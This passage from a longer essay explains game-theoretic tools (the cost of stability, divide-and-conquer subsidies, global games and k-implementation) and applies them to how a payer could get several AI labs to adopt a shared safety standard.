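A coalitional game assigns every group S a value v(S), the most its members can earn together. The members can divide this amount however they like, which requires that they can pay one another. The core is the set of ways to divide the whole group's value that give every subgroup at least what it could earn by leaving.

Some games have an empty core, meaning that however the players divide their earnings, some group could earn more by leaving. Suppose three players earn 1 if at least two of them work together, and nothing otherwise. However they divide the 1, some pair gets a total of 2/3 or less and could earn 1 by leaving. If all three split it equally, any pair could do this. If two of them take half each, the third can offer one of them 3/4 and keep 1/4.

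An all-or-nothing game like this has a non-empty core only if some player belongs to every successful group, and any division in the core splits the entire gain among such players. Suppose customers trust a safety certificate only if the market leader and at least one of several other labs carry it. The only stable agreement then gives the leader the entire gain.

### The smallest outside payment

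Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, consider a payer that adds an amount Δ to the players' earnings on condition that nobody leaves. The cost of stability is the smallest Δ that makes the core non-empty. It is the solution to a linear programme, in which pᵢ is player i's share and N is the group of all players:

minimise Δ, subject to

- Σ pᵢ over all players = v(N) + Δ
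- Σ pᵢ over the members of S ≥ v(S), for every group S
- pᵢ ≥ 0 and Δ ≥ 0

In the three-player game, each of the three pairs must receive at least 1. Adding these conditions counts every player twice, so twice the total must be at least 3, which makes the total at least 3/2. The players earn 1 together, so the payer must add at least 1/2. Giving each player 1/2 meets every condition, so a subsidy of 1/2 is enough.

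The same method works when players share a cost. *Bounds on the Cost of Stabilizing a Cooperative Game* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which three hospitals need an X-ray machine. A $5 million machine serves two of them, and a $9 million machine serves all three. However they split the $9 million, some pair pays at least $6 million and would rather buy the smaller machine. Preventing this means charging no pair more than $5 million, which limits the hospitals' total contribution to $7.5 million. The city must therefore pay the remaining $1.5 million.

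A penalty for leaving can replace the subsidy. In the three-player game, charging any group that leaves 1/3 makes the equal split stable, because a pair that left would get 2/3, the same as it gets by staying. The 2018 paper proves that when the core is empty, the cost of stability is at least n/(n − 1) times the smallest such penalty, where n is the number of players. In this game the ratio is 3/2. A penalty that works is never collected, because no group leaves, but the payer needs the power to impose it.

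### How large can the payment get?

The payment depends on how much smaller groups can earn. The table gives upper limits on the payment as a multiple of what all the players earn together. The first four rows come from the 2018 paper, and the last follows from an argument below.

| Kind of game | Limit with n players | Limit with 9 players |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a player never lowers a group's value | n − 1 | 8 |
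| Separate groups never lose by merging (superadditive) | √n − 1 | 2 |
| Superadditive, and a group succeeds if its members' combined weight reaches a quota | below 1 | below 1 |
| Superadditive, and only a group's size matters | (n − 1)/(n + 1) | 0.8 |
| Each player adds more to a larger group (convex) | 0 | 0 |

In a superadditive game with three players, the required subsidy is at most half of what the players earn together, and the majority game needs exactly that much. With more players, the subsidy can exceed their total earnings. One example has seven players and seven trios, arranged so that each player belongs to three trios and any two trios share exactly one player. A group earns 1 if it contains a complete trio and 0 otherwise. Each trio must receive at least 1 to stay. Adding these seven conditions counts every player three times, so the players must receive at least 7/3 in total.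 They earn only 1 together, so the payer must supply at least 4/3.

Four labs could face a milder version of this problem. Suppose a certificate is worth 1 in total if the market leader and any other lab carry it, or if the three smaller labs all do. The leader then needs 2/3 and each of the others 1/3, for a total of 5/3, so the payer must add 2/3. The subsidy is needed because several overlapping groups could each run a successful certificate without the rest.

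### When some groups cannot form

These limits assume that any group can leave. *Subsidies, Stability, and Restricted Cooperation in Coalitional Games* (Meir, Rosenschein and Malizia, 2011) studies what happens when some groups can't. In its example, three companies could earn $12 million from a joint advertising campaign. Companies A and B could earn $10 million without C, and each company could earn $4 million alone. To stay, A and B together need at least $10 million and C needs at least $4 million, so a payer must add $2 million. If A and B cannot work together without C, no subsidy is necessary, because the $12 million is enough to give each company $4 million.

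In superadditive games, if only pairs and single players can leave, the payment is never more than half of what the whole group earns. If the players belong to fixed blocs and only members of the same bloc can leave together, the size of the largest bloc replaces n in the √n − 1 limit. If groups can form only along lines of communication, and those lines contain no loops, the core is known never to be empty.

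The majority game illustrates the last result. If players 1 and 3 can deal with each other only through player 2, every successful group includes player 2, so giving that player the whole payoff of 1 is stable. A payer could save money by making one lab the go-between for all the others, but that lab could then demand most of the gains. A neutral secretariat that refused to help organise a breakaway would be a better go-between, though it is hard to see how anyone would stop two labs from talking directly.

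### Paying a player outside the group

A payer may care only about a particular group, such as the two leading labs. Paying only the members of that group isn't always the cheapest option, as a counterexample in Bachrach and colleagues' 2009 paper shows. The example is the majority game again, with a payer who wants players 1 and 2 to work together and doesn't mind what player 3 does.

If player 3 has nothing, it will offer either of the others nearly the whole 1 to form a partnership. Players 1 and 2 must therefore get 1 each to have no reason to accept. They earn only 1 between them, so the payer must add another 1. The payer can cut this cost to 1/2 by giving player 3 a payment of 1/2 instead, while players 1 and 2 split their own earnings equally. Every pair then has 1 in total, so no pair can do better by forming a new partnership.

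For a safety standard, this would mean paying a lab that hasn't adopted it not to lure adopters away. A public payer would probably struggle to defend that payment, even if it were the cheapest option.

### Why the four labs need no outside money

A game is convex if every player adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group inside it. The majority game is not convex, because the second player to join adds 1 and the third adds nothing.

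Convex games always have a non-empty core. One division in the core comes from having the players join one at a time and paying each the amount it adds when it joins. These payments sum to the value of the whole group. When a member of any subgroup joins, the players already present include everyone who would have been there if the subgroup were forming alone, and possibly others. Because the game is convex, those others can't reduce the amount the member adds. The subgroup's members therefore together receive at least the subgroup's value, so the subgroup has no reason to leave.

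The four-lab example is convex. A, B, C and D can earn 16, 20, 24 and 36 by following their own practices. No group of two or three labs can earn more by adopting the standard without the rest. A, B and C come closest, earning 60 either way. All four together earn 120 if they adopt the standard and 96 if they don't. Each lab that joins therefore adds its own-practice payoff, and the last to join adds a further 24.

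The core is the set of all divisions of the total payoff of 120 that give each lab at least what it would get by following its own practice. If A, B and C each pay D 2, they cover its shortfall of 6. A, B and C then end up with 28 each and D with 36, and no group of labs can do better by leaving.

This works only if the labs that gain from the standard gain at least as much as the others lose. If each fellow adopter were worth 8 instead of 10, A and B would together gain 12, just enough to cover D's loss. At 7, they would gain only 6, while C and D would lose 18. An outside payer would then have to provide the remaining 12, even if A and B gave all their gains to C and D.

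### When labs choose the payments themselves

A stable division is useful only if the labs can agree on it, and binding promises are one way to do so. In the two-lab prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a lab whose rival adopts gains 8 by defecting. Suppose each lab promises to pay the other slightly more than 8 if the other adopts. A lab that defects while its rival adopts would still owe its payment but receive none, so adopting becomes each lab's best choice. When both adopt, the payments cancel out.

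Players can also use promises to gain an advantage. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates an earlier result by Jackson and Wilkie with a game in which two drivers can each swerve or go straight. The best outcome for the pair is for driver 1 to swerve and driver 2 to go straight, which gives driver 1 a payoff of 1 and driver 2 a payoff of 2. If driver 2 swerves and driver 1 goes straight, driver 1 gets 2 and driver 2 gets 0. If both go straight, each loses 10.

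Driver 1 now promises to pay driver 2 20 if the best outcome occurs, in which driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight. Driver 1 would then get −19 from that outcome, so driver 1 will go straight whatever driver 2 does, and driver 2 has to swerve. Driver 1 never pays the 20 and gets 2 instead of 1, while the pair's total falls from 3 to 2.

Geffner and colleagues propose that players make their promises in small steps. In each round, every player may add promises up to a small limit, and another round follows only if everyone agrees. If someone makes an unexpected promise, the others can stop and fall back on the original equilibrium, because a single round of promises is too small to destroy it. The researchers prove that if the original equilibrium is robust to small changes in payoffs, then with a suitable limit, the players can reach any division of the highest possible total that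 gives each of them more than they had in that equilibrium.

The four labs meet these conditions, because a lab that adopts alone loses at least 16. Starting from no adoption, A, B and C could each make D a series of small promises, payable if all four adopt, until D expects more than 6. Geffner and colleagues also consider threats to destroy one's own money, but these would not work here, because they reach only outcomes that everyone already prefers to the original equilibrium, and D prefers no adoption.

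The theorem shows that a good agreement can be an equilibrium, but not that labs will reach it. A, B and C would each like the other two to pay more. Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing on a default, such as an equal split of the gains, and argue that players usually avoid outcomes that are worse for everyone. That seems optimistic for companies that compete for the same customers, and competition law may restrict such payments.

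### Groups that leave without sharing money

If labs cannot pay one another, a group will leave only if every member gains, so a stable outcome must be a strong equilibrium. Anshelevich and Sekar show that one always exists in their coordination games when there are two strategies. To find it, they adapt their procedure for finding a Nash equilibrium by starting everyone on strategy 1 and letting whole groups move to strategy 2. No group will move back, because whichever of its members left first preferred strategy 2 even when it had fewer players and strategy 1 had more.

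With three strategies, a strong equilibrium may not exist even if every pair shares its gains equally. Anshelevich and Sekar give a five-player example in which, at every Nash equilibrium, two players on different strategies can both gain by moving together to the third. They can guarantee only an approximate strong equilibrium, in which any group that moves together includes at least one player whose payoff at most doubles.

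They also study a remedy that doesn't involve paying players. In a narrower class of games, players care only about which others choose the same strategy as they do, and some pairs gain nothing from matching. If the payer can arrange for these pairs to gain a fraction ω of the usual amount, with ω at least one half, no departing group can raise every member's payoff by more than a factor of 1/ω. At ω = 1, a strong equilibrium exists. A standards body might do something similar by getting labs that have no dealings with each other to accept each other's test results.

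Transfers have a clearer effect in the earlier variation, where C and D can write a laxer standard of their own and get 34 and 46 by leaving together. If neither can pay the other, a payer can keep both for 10. D needs 6 to stay rather than leave alone, and C needs 4, which brings it to 34, so it gains nothing by joining D. If C and D can share money, 10 is not enough. Even with that subsidy, they would have a combined 70 inside the standard and 80 outside it, so D could compensate C for leaving. Keeping both would then cost 20.

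If A and B can contribute too, they can pay the 20 themselves. With payoffs of 18, 22, 34 and 46, which add up to 120, no group has a reason to leave, so an outside payer again needs to pay nothing. Transfers make breakaways easier to organise, but they also let the labs that benefit most from the standard pay to prevent them.

### When a group's earnings depend on everyone else

The analysis of the core above assumes that a departing group earns the same whatever the remaining players do. This is a poor assumption for competitors, because a lab that drops a slow testing procedure gains more if its rivals keep following it than if they drop it too. Eyckmans and Finus (2009) call this approach "ill-suited" to problems in which outsiders' actions affect a group's worth. A partition function instead gives a group a separate value for each way the other players might organise themselves.

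In the two-lab prisoner's dilemma, the labs earn 20 together if both adopt. If each lab expects the other to defect once it leaves, each would earn 6 by leaving, and the agreement needs no subsidy. If each expects the other to keep adopting, each would earn 18 by leaving, so the labs need 36 in total to stay and a payer must add 16. The mutual promises above avoid this subsidy because a lab that defects still has to pay what it promised.

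The four-lab example has a related problem, even though the labs don't take one another's customers. Suppose A adopts the standard but refuses to contribute to the payment of 6 to D. B and C gain 16 between them from full adoption, so they would still be willing to pay D, and A would get the full 30 without contributing. B and C can reason the same way. If all three expect the others to pay, each wants 30 and D wants 36, for a total of 126. The labs earn only 120, so the outside payment needed rises from zero to 6.

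The payment that makes full adoption a Nash equilibrium is also 6, because both figures equal the sum of the labs' regrets. A lab that can count on the others to keep adopting will demand the best payoff it could get while they do, and these demands exceed the labs' actual earnings by that sum. Payments between labs therefore reduce the outside subsidy only if a lab expects to lose something by refusing to take part. Geffner and colleagues' small steps create that risk of loss, because all the labs return to no adoption if one stops cooperating.

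Bachrach and colleagues listed partition function games as future work in 2009 and again in 2018, so the limits in the table do not cover them. Montero (2021), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, studied a bargaining model with externalities in which randomly chosen players propose agreements. If every set of groups would profit from merging, the players reach an agreement without delay, but even then the groups they form need not be efficient. Labs could therefore settle on two rival standards when a single standard would earn them more in total.

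A standards body could reduce free-riding by denying its certificate and shared tests to labs that don't pay their share. If lab A then refused to pay, it would get only the 16 from its own practice instead of 30, so it would do better to contribute 2 and keep 28.

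## How much more does it cost to move labs from no adoption to full adoption?

Paying lab D 6 keeps all four labs on the standard once they have adopted it, but no adoption is also an equilibrium, so labs that haven't started may never do so. *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities* (Bernstein and Winter, 2010) cites experiments in which players benefited from one another's participation, yet typically nobody took part.

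To rule this out, the payments must make full adoption the only equilibrium, which is called unique implementation. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) studies a payer that cannot steer players to the equilibrium it prefers, and one that must offer everyone the same terms. In the four-lab example, the payer spends 6 if neither restriction applies, 36 if it cannot steer the labs, and 64 if it must also offer them equal terms.

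### Paying the labs in order

The payer reduces the cost to 36 with a divide-and-conquer scheme, which ranks the labs and pays each one enough to adopt even if only the labs ranked before it adopt.

| Lab, in order | Adoption cost | Gain from labs ranked before it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| D | 36 | 30 | 6 |
| Total | 96 | 60 | 36 |

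A's payment covers its whole cost, so A adopts whatever the others do. B can work this out. It expects at least 10 from A's company, and its payment covers the rest. C can then count on A and B, and D on all three. (As with D's 6, a real payer would add a little to each amount.)

No cheaper set of flat payments would work. If full adoption is the only equilibrium, the outcome with no adoption can't be one, so some lab must be willing to adopt alone, which takes a payment equal to its full cost. Adoption by that lab alone can't be an equilibrium either. That lab has no reason to leave, so a second lab must want to join, which takes a payment equal to its cost minus 10. The same reasoning applies to the third and fourth labs. For any payments that work, the labs can therefore be ranked in this way. Chan (2025) credits this result to Segal in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*.

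The order in which labs adopt changes the total cost only if the payer cannot charge labs. Each pair of labs saves the payer 10, because the later adopter needs 10 less once the other has adopted. There are six pairs, so if the payer could charge labs as well as pay them, every order would cost 96 − 60 = 36. In the reverse order (D, C, B, A), D needs 36, C needs 14 and B needs nothing, while A would adopt even if it had to pay 14. A payer that cannot charge A therefore spends 50. Without charges, only four of the 24 possible orders cost 36, and they all put D last and A first or second. D, the holdout, is most expensive to win over first, when it needs the full 36. Once the other three have adopted, it needs 30 less, leaving 6 to pay.

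If the payer must give every lab the same grant, the grant has to be 16, which is enough for A to adopt alone. The other three labs then adopt too, and the grants total 64. Making adoption the best choice for every lab, whatever the others do, takes the full 96.

A standard with several levels may allow a cheaper scheme. In one of Chan's examples, player 1 can act or not, and player 2 can do nothing, take a small step or take a large one. The small step is worth nothing to player 2, but either step makes acting worth 1 to player 1. Once player 1 acts, the large step is worth 2 to player 2. Whoever runs the scheme could charge for participation and collect 2 by offering player 2 only the large step, or almost 3 by also offering a token payment for the small step. Player 2 never takes the small step, but because of the offer, player 1 can count on player 2 to do at least that much. A standards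 body could use a basic tier in the same way, even if no lab ended up in it.

The extra 30 needed to start the standard may not be a permanent cost. Once all four labs have adopted, A, B and C would stay without payment, so a payer that reviewed its payments every year could cut the total to 6. But a lab that has to make a large investment it can't recover will want to know what happens if the payment ends and the others leave, and it may ask for a longer commitment.

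### Why identical players get different payments

The ranking in the four-lab example partly reflects the labs' different costs. But a payer may need a ranking even if the players are identical, as Winter (2003) showed for teams in *Incentives and Discrimination*.

In Winter's model, each member of a team works on one task, and the project succeeds only if all of them complete their tasks. Suppose the team has three members. A member who makes an effort, at a cost of 1, is certain to complete the task, while one who makes no effort has a 50% chance. A payer sees only whether the project succeeds, so it promises each member a reward if it does.

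If no other member works, one member's effort raises the chance of success from 1/8 to 1/4, so the reward must be 8 to justify a cost of 1. If one other member works, the chance rises from 1/4 to 1/2 and a reward of 4 is enough. If both others work, it rises from 1/2 to 1 and a reward of 2 is enough. The cheapest rewards that make full effort the only equilibrium are therefore 8, 4 and 2, for a total of 14. Equal rewards would have to be 8 each, or 24 in total. Rewards of 2 each would make full effort an equilibrium, but the members might all stay idle instead.

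Winter proved that the optimal rewards must all differ exactly when returns are increasing, meaning that each additional member who works raises the chance of success by more than the one before. Tiny differences in the members' costs can then decide who gets which reward. In lecture slides also titled *Incentives and Discrimination*, Winter (2024) gives the three members costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, and the optimal rewards are 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004 respectively.

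The same thing happens with labs. Suppose all four labs had an adoption cost of 20 and still gained 10 from each fellow adopter. Under full adoption, each would gain 30, which exceeds its cost, so adoption would hold without a subsidy. To move the labs there from no adoption, the payer would give one lab 20, another 10 and the remaining two nothing, for a total of 30. Equal grants would have to be 20 each, for a total of 80.

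These costs arise because the players choose separately and at the same time. According to Winter's slides, if groups of members can coordinate their choices, the lowest reward (2 for each member here) is enough, because all three prefer working together to staying idle together. If the labs in the four-lab example could coordinate, paying D slightly more than 6 would be enough, because all four would gain by moving together from no adoption to full adoption.

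The same payment would also work if the labs committed publicly one after another and could not back out. The last lab would join if the other three had. The third lab could foresee this, so it would join if the first two had, and the same reasoning extends back to the first lab. Winter likewise found that smaller rewards are enough when the choices are sequential. Having all four labs sign a binding commitment at once could therefore save the payer nearly 30. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are already planning their standards body together, so a payer might need less than the divide-and-conquer total to help them.

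### When one lab matters more to the other

In the four-lab example, any two labs gain equally from each other's adoption. Bernstein and Winter drop this assumption. A small lab may gain a lot from using the same certificate as the market leader, while the leader gains very little from the small lab's adoption.

Suppose adopting the standard costs each of two labs 20. Lab 1 gains 10 from adopting alongside lab 2, and lab 2 gains 30 from adopting alongside lab 1. If the payer starts with lab 1, it pays 20, and lab 2 then joins without a subsidy because its gain of 30 exceeds its cost. If the payer starts with lab 2, it pays 20 and must then pay lab 1 another 10 to cover the rest of its cost. The total is 20 in the first order and 30 in the second, so the payer should start with the lab whose adoption benefits the other more.

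With more labs, Bernstein and Winter find the order by treating each pair as a match. Lab A beats lab B if B gains more from A's participation than A gains from B's. If the results are consistent, the payer ranks the labs by their wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no order agrees with all three results, so the payer has to go against the result with the smallest difference between the two labs' gains.

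Popularity alone doesn't put a lab first, because a lab whose participation everyone values may gain just as much from everyone else's. Chan reaches a similar conclusion about networks, where a player with many connections benefits many others but benefits from those others too. In shopping malls, by contrast, the benefits run mostly one way, because large anchor stores draw customers to the smaller shops around them. Bernstein and Winter cite data showing that anchor stores take up more than 58% of the space in US malls but pay only 10% of the rent.

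Uneven gains can also lower the total cost. Suppose again that each lab has a cost of 20, but now their gains from each other add up to 20.

| Lab 1's gain | Lab 2's gain | Cost of holding full adoption | Cost of making it the only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The payer has to set lab 1's payment as if no other lab will adopt the standard, so any gain lab 1 would get from others adopting doesn't reduce that payment. Shifting the gain to lab 2 reduces the payment lab 2 needs. When lab 2 gets all of it, moving the labs from no adoption to full adoption costs no more than keeping them there.

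Anshelevich and Sekar instead recommend nearly equal sharing, but they were concerned with holding an outcome in place, and their advice suits labs with larger gains. If the gains add up to 40, an even split holds full adoption without payment, while a split of 10 and 30 requires a payment of 10. Starting the standard costs 20 in both cases, because lab 2 joins without payment once it gains 20. A gain above 20 helps the payer only if the payer can charge lab 2 for joining, as Bernstein and Winter's model allows.

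All of this applies to benefits that only adopters receive. If a benefit, such as greater public trust in the whole industry, also reaches labs that don't adopt, Chan finds that a lab's influence on the others should no longer affect its place in the order. The payer should start with the labs that value the benefit least.

### Labs that are slightly unsure of the payoffs

The divide-and-conquer scheme has to pay A its full cost because A may believe that nobody else will adopt. Heijmans shows that a little uncertainty about the payoffs can rule out this belief, which changes who should get the money.

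Suppose adopting brings each lab an extra payoff x, such as the value customers place on certified models. Nobody knows x exactly, but each lab has a private estimate with a small error. A coordination game with this kind of uncertainty is called a global game.

A lab with a very high estimate of x will adopt even if it expects no other lab to. A lab with a slightly lower estimate knows that some of its rivals probably have very high estimates, so it expects them to adopt and does so too. This makes adoption attractive at a still lower estimate, and the argument repeats for lower and lower estimates. The same reasoning works upwards from very low estimates, where adopting is a mistake even if every other lab adopts. When the errors are small enough, the two chains of reasoning meet at a single threshold. Every lab with an estimate above it adopts, and the rest stay out.

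To set the subsidy, the payer has to know how much a lab expects to gain from fellow adopters when its estimate is exactly at the threshold. Each of the other three labs adopts if its own estimate is higher. All the errors come from the same distribution, and within such a narrow range no value of x is noticeably more likely than another, so the lab's estimate is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth. The lab is therefore equally likely to have 0, 1, 2 or 3 fellow adopters, and its expected gain from them is (0 + 10 + 20 + 30)/4 = 15.

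The subsidy must make the lab indifferent at this point. In Heijmans's formula, lab i receives

sᵢ = cᵢ − x̃ − (1/N) Σ wᵢ(n)

Here cᵢ is the lab's adoption cost, x̃ is the threshold the payer chooses, N is the number of labs, and wᵢ(n) is the lab's gain from n fellow adopters. The sum runs from n = 0 to n = N − 1. The four-lab example has no extra amount x, so the payer sets x̃ to 0. The subsidies are then 1 for A, 5 for B, 9 for C and 21 for D, which again add up to 36.

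Each of these subsidies is 15 too small to make a lab adopt alone. If the labs knew the payoffs exactly, it would still be an equilibrium for no lab to adopt, and the payer's offers might achieve nothing. The scheme works because no lab near the threshold can be sure that the others will stay out. Each subsidy also leads the other labs to expect more adoption, which makes them more willing to adopt, and this encourages the subsidized lab further. Heijmans calls this feedback the unraveling effect.

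The payer can also spend too much. For four identical labs with the gains used here, Heijmans's result implies a limit of 15 per lab. Above that, the labs would sometimes all adopt the standard even though it left all of them worse off, not counting the subsidy. Heijmans gives nuclear power as an example of a payer backing the wrong technology. The US Navy's early preference for light-water reactors helped them dominate the industry, although there is now evidence that two alternatives known at the time were better. A payer that subsidises a set of safety tests before anyone knows which tests work could make the same mistake.

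### Why both schemes cost 36

Both schemes start from the labs' total cost of 96 and subtract the labs' gains from other labs adopting. The divide-and-conquer scheme deducts 0, 10, 20 and 30 for the four labs. Heijmans's formula deducts the average of those amounts, 15, for each lab, so the total deduction is 60 under both schemes. The totals also match when the gains rise in unequal steps, as long as all the labs have the same pattern of gains and no payment in the divide-and-conquer scheme would fall below zero.

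A more general explanation uses the game's potential, a number that changes by exactly a player's gain or loss when that player switches. Let the potential be 0 when no lab adopts. Adding A, B, C and D in turn changes it by −16, −10, −4 and −6, so full adoption has a potential of −36. As Chan notes, small uncertainties of the kind above lead players in such games to the outcome with the highest potential. The payer therefore has to raise the potential of full adoption by 36 without giving any smaller group of adopters a higher potential.

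Several sets of payments do this, including a grant of 9 to every lab. With these grants, the potential is −7 if only A adopts, −8 if A and B do, −3 if A, B and C do, and 0 if all four do. Every other group's potential is also below 0. So if the labs are slightly unsure of the payoffs, equal grants cost a little over 36 instead of 64. Heijmans's formula gives different amounts because it requires all four labs to switch at exactly the same estimate. With equal grants, A switches at a slightly lower estimate than D, but the difference disappears as the errors shrink.

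The divide-and-conquer payments belong to the same family. Heijmans also considers a payer that wants different players to switch at different thresholds. If A's threshold is the lowest, and the thresholds are further apart than the errors can reach, then A at its threshold expects no other lab to adopt, B at its threshold expects only A to adopt, and so on. As the thresholds move closer together, the formula gives payments of 16, 10, 4 and 6. Equal treatment of identical players, which Heijmans presents as a sharp break with earlier work, therefore depends on which thresholds the payer chooses.

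Both schemes cost 36, but Heijmans's subsidies work only if the labs don't know the payoffs exactly, while the divide-and-conquer scheme works either way. Chan shows more generally that a suitably ranked scheme is the cheapest for any payer at least as pessimistic about the players' choices as the highest-potential rule. In experiments, however, spreading the money seems to work better. *Comparing Subsidies to Solve Coordination Failure* (Heijmans and Suetens, 2025) tested divide-and-conquer subsidies against subsidies that make efficient coordination risk dominant. In a two-player game, this means that each player would choose to coordinate efficiently if the other were equally likely to choose either action. The cheapest subsidies of each kind cost the same in total, but the risk-dominance subsidies increased coordination more effectively or at lower cost.

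The two schemes' totals, both 36, would differ if some labs needed no payment. For the four identical labs with a cost of 20, Heijmans's formula gives each lab 5, for a total of 20, while the divide-and-conquer scheme costs 30. The difference is the 10 that the last lab would pay to join, which the payer loses if it can't charge that lab.

The costs of the two schemes would also differ if gains were uneven. In the two-lab case with gains of 5 and 15, Heijmans's formula gives 17.5 to lab 1 and 12.5 to lab 2, or 30 in total. The divide-and-conquer scheme costs 25 in the cheaper order and 35 in the other. The formula gives each lab the average of what it would receive across all possible orders, after subtracting any charges. So a payer that knows which lab has more influence can spend less by choosing the order.

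### Paying a few labs in full

In 2012, Sakovics and Steiner also used a global game to design subsidies, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Heijmans. In their model, a project succeeds if enough people invest in it. The best policy covers the full costs of some investors and pays the rest nothing. It favours the investors who matter most to the project's success and those with the least reason to invest.

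Heijmans attributes the difference to what the payer knows. In Sakovics and Steiner's model, the payer knows that everyone investing is the efficient outcome, and the uncertainty is about how much investment the project needs. In Heijmans's model, the payer must commit to its subsidies before it knows whether full participation is efficient.

This explanation is incomplete because the payer's aim also matters. Sakovics and Steiner look for the cheapest policy, whereas Heijmans looks for the subsidies that make every player switch at the same point. If lab 1 gains 5 and lab 2 gains 15, the cheapest policy pays lab 1 its full cost of 20 and lab 2 only 5. This holds even if the labs are slightly unsure of the payoffs and the payer doesn't know whether adoption is efficient. Chan shows that in global games the cheapest scheme still ranks players whenever they differ in how much they gain relative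 to how much they matter to others, which supports this reading.

For a safety standard, paying a few labs in full makes most sense if their participation largely decides whether the standard succeeds. This might be true of a certificate that customers would ignore unless the market leader adopted it. The four labs are equally important to one another, so paying only some of them in full costs the same 36 as spreading the money among all four.

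### What the payer must know and the labs must believe

The schemes differ as much in what they ask the labs to believe as in what they cost.

| Result of the payments | A | B | C | D | Total | What a lab must believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adoption is an equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | The other three will adopt |
| It is the only equilibrium, with ranked payments | 16 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 36 | Labs ranked before it will adopt |
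| It is the only equilibrium, with uncertain payoffs | 1 | 5 | 9 | 21 | 36 | At the threshold, any number of others is equally likely |
| It is the only equilibrium, with equal grants and known payoffs | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 64 | Labs with lower costs will adopt |
| Adopting is always each lab's best choice | 16 | 20 | 24 | 36 | 96 | Nothing about the others |

Ranked payments require accurate estimates of the labs' costs, especially the first lab's, whereas a payer that spends 96 needs only an upper estimate of each. If A's true cost is 17 instead of 16, A will not adopt alone, and no adoption becomes an equilibrium again even if the other three estimates are right. If the payer underestimates D's cost by 1, A, B and C still adopt and only D stays out. A payer with a little extra money should therefore add it to the payments to the first labs in the order.

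The other labs must also know what the payer has offered A. In *Private contracting with externalities*, Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017) found that divide-and-conquer offers can work when they are public but not when they are private, at least if a player who receives an unexpected offer doesn't revise its beliefs about the others' offers. Heijmans's scheme also depends on public subsidies. The payer doesn't need to know how the labs' errors are distributed, but it does need to know the costs and gains, and the labs must reason through many rounds of what their rivals will think. The labs have large staffs and a lot at stake, so they may be better at this than participants in an experiment, but it is less clear whether each would trust its rivals to reason the same way.

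Ranked payments are also hard to defend as fair. Compared with keeping its own practice, A ends up 30 better off, B 20 and C 10, while D gains nothing. The objection is stronger for identical labs, because the payer's only reason to favour one over another is that somebody has to go first. *Fair Team Contracts* (Chen, Castiglioni and Li, 2025) proposes calling a contract fair if no two team members would gain by swapping pay, once everyone had adjusted to the swap. The divide-and-conquer scheme for four identical labs fails this test, because a lab that receives nothing would gain 20 by changing places with the first.

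In Chen and colleagues' model, the best fair contract, which may pay members different amounts, can earn the payer about 1.445 times as much as the best contract with equal pay. That figure is for projects in which each additional member contributes no more than the one before, so it doesn't apply to labs whose gains reinforce one another.

Heijmans's subsidies are fairer by another standard, because they leave every lab exactly 15 better off than it would be under its own practice, although D, the most reluctant lab, gets by far the largest payment. Equal grants would be easier for a public body to explain. In the four-lab example, equal grants cost 28 more than ranked payments if the labs know the payoffs exactly, and no more if the labs are slightly unsure of them.

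The payer may be able to avoid treating labs unequally by changing the form of its offers. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020) show that when the payer makes its offers privately, the best scheme gives identical team members identical bonuses. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) describes unequal pay as necessary for a unique equilibrium when the payer can observe only a player's own action or the group's joint result. If the payer can also make each lab's payment depend on what the other labs do, it can make full adoption the only equilibrium without favouring any lab.

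## Can a promise that is seldom paid replace a subsidy?

If a flat payment is large enough to persuade a lab to adopt the standard alone, it costs the payer just as much when every lab adopts. A payment that depends on how many other labs adopt avoids this waste.

In the two-lab coordination game, a lab gets 10 if both adopt, 0 if it adopts alone and 6 if it defects. If the payer promises 7 to any lab that adopts alone, adopting beats defecting by 10 to 6 when the other lab adopts and by 7 to 6 when it defects. Both labs therefore adopt, so the payer owes nothing.

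The idea goes back at least to *Adoption externalities as public goods* (Dybvig and Spatt, 1983). *A Simple Inducement Scheme to Overcome Adoption Externalities* (Park, 2003) explains that their scheme insures adopters against low adoption. People with this insurance adopt, so low adoption never happens. Deposit insurance rests on similar reasoning. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig) shows that a bank run can be one of several equilibria and that government insurance can help prevent it.

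### What a promise has to cost

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) works out the cost of such promises for games in general. The payer can promise payments that depend on what everyone does, but cannot change the rules, forbid any choice or charge the players. The paper assumes only that no player uses a dominated strategy, meaning one for which some alternative always does at least as well and sometimes does better.

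A set of promises is a k-implementation of a target outcome if the target is the only outcome left once players discard their dominated strategies, and the payer then hands over at most k. Promises attached to other outcomes do not count towards k, however large they are. The smallest possible k for a target z is

k(z) = Σ max [uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)]

Here zᵢ is player i's part in the target, z₋ᵢ is everyone else's part, and the maximum is taken over all choices xᵢ open to player i. Each term is one player's regret, and the price is the sum of these regrets. In a Nash equilibrium every regret is zero, so a payer can make any Nash equilibrium the only undominated outcome without spending anything.

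To prove this, Monderer and Tennenholtz consider every combination of choices the other players could make. For each one, the payer promises player i just enough to make its part in the target as good as its best alternative. At the target, that amount is the player's regret, and the payer can't promise less or the player would do better by switching. Domination also requires the target choice to be strictly better in at least one case, so the payer adds a small bonus in some case where another player has strayed from the target, and pays no bonus if nobody strays.

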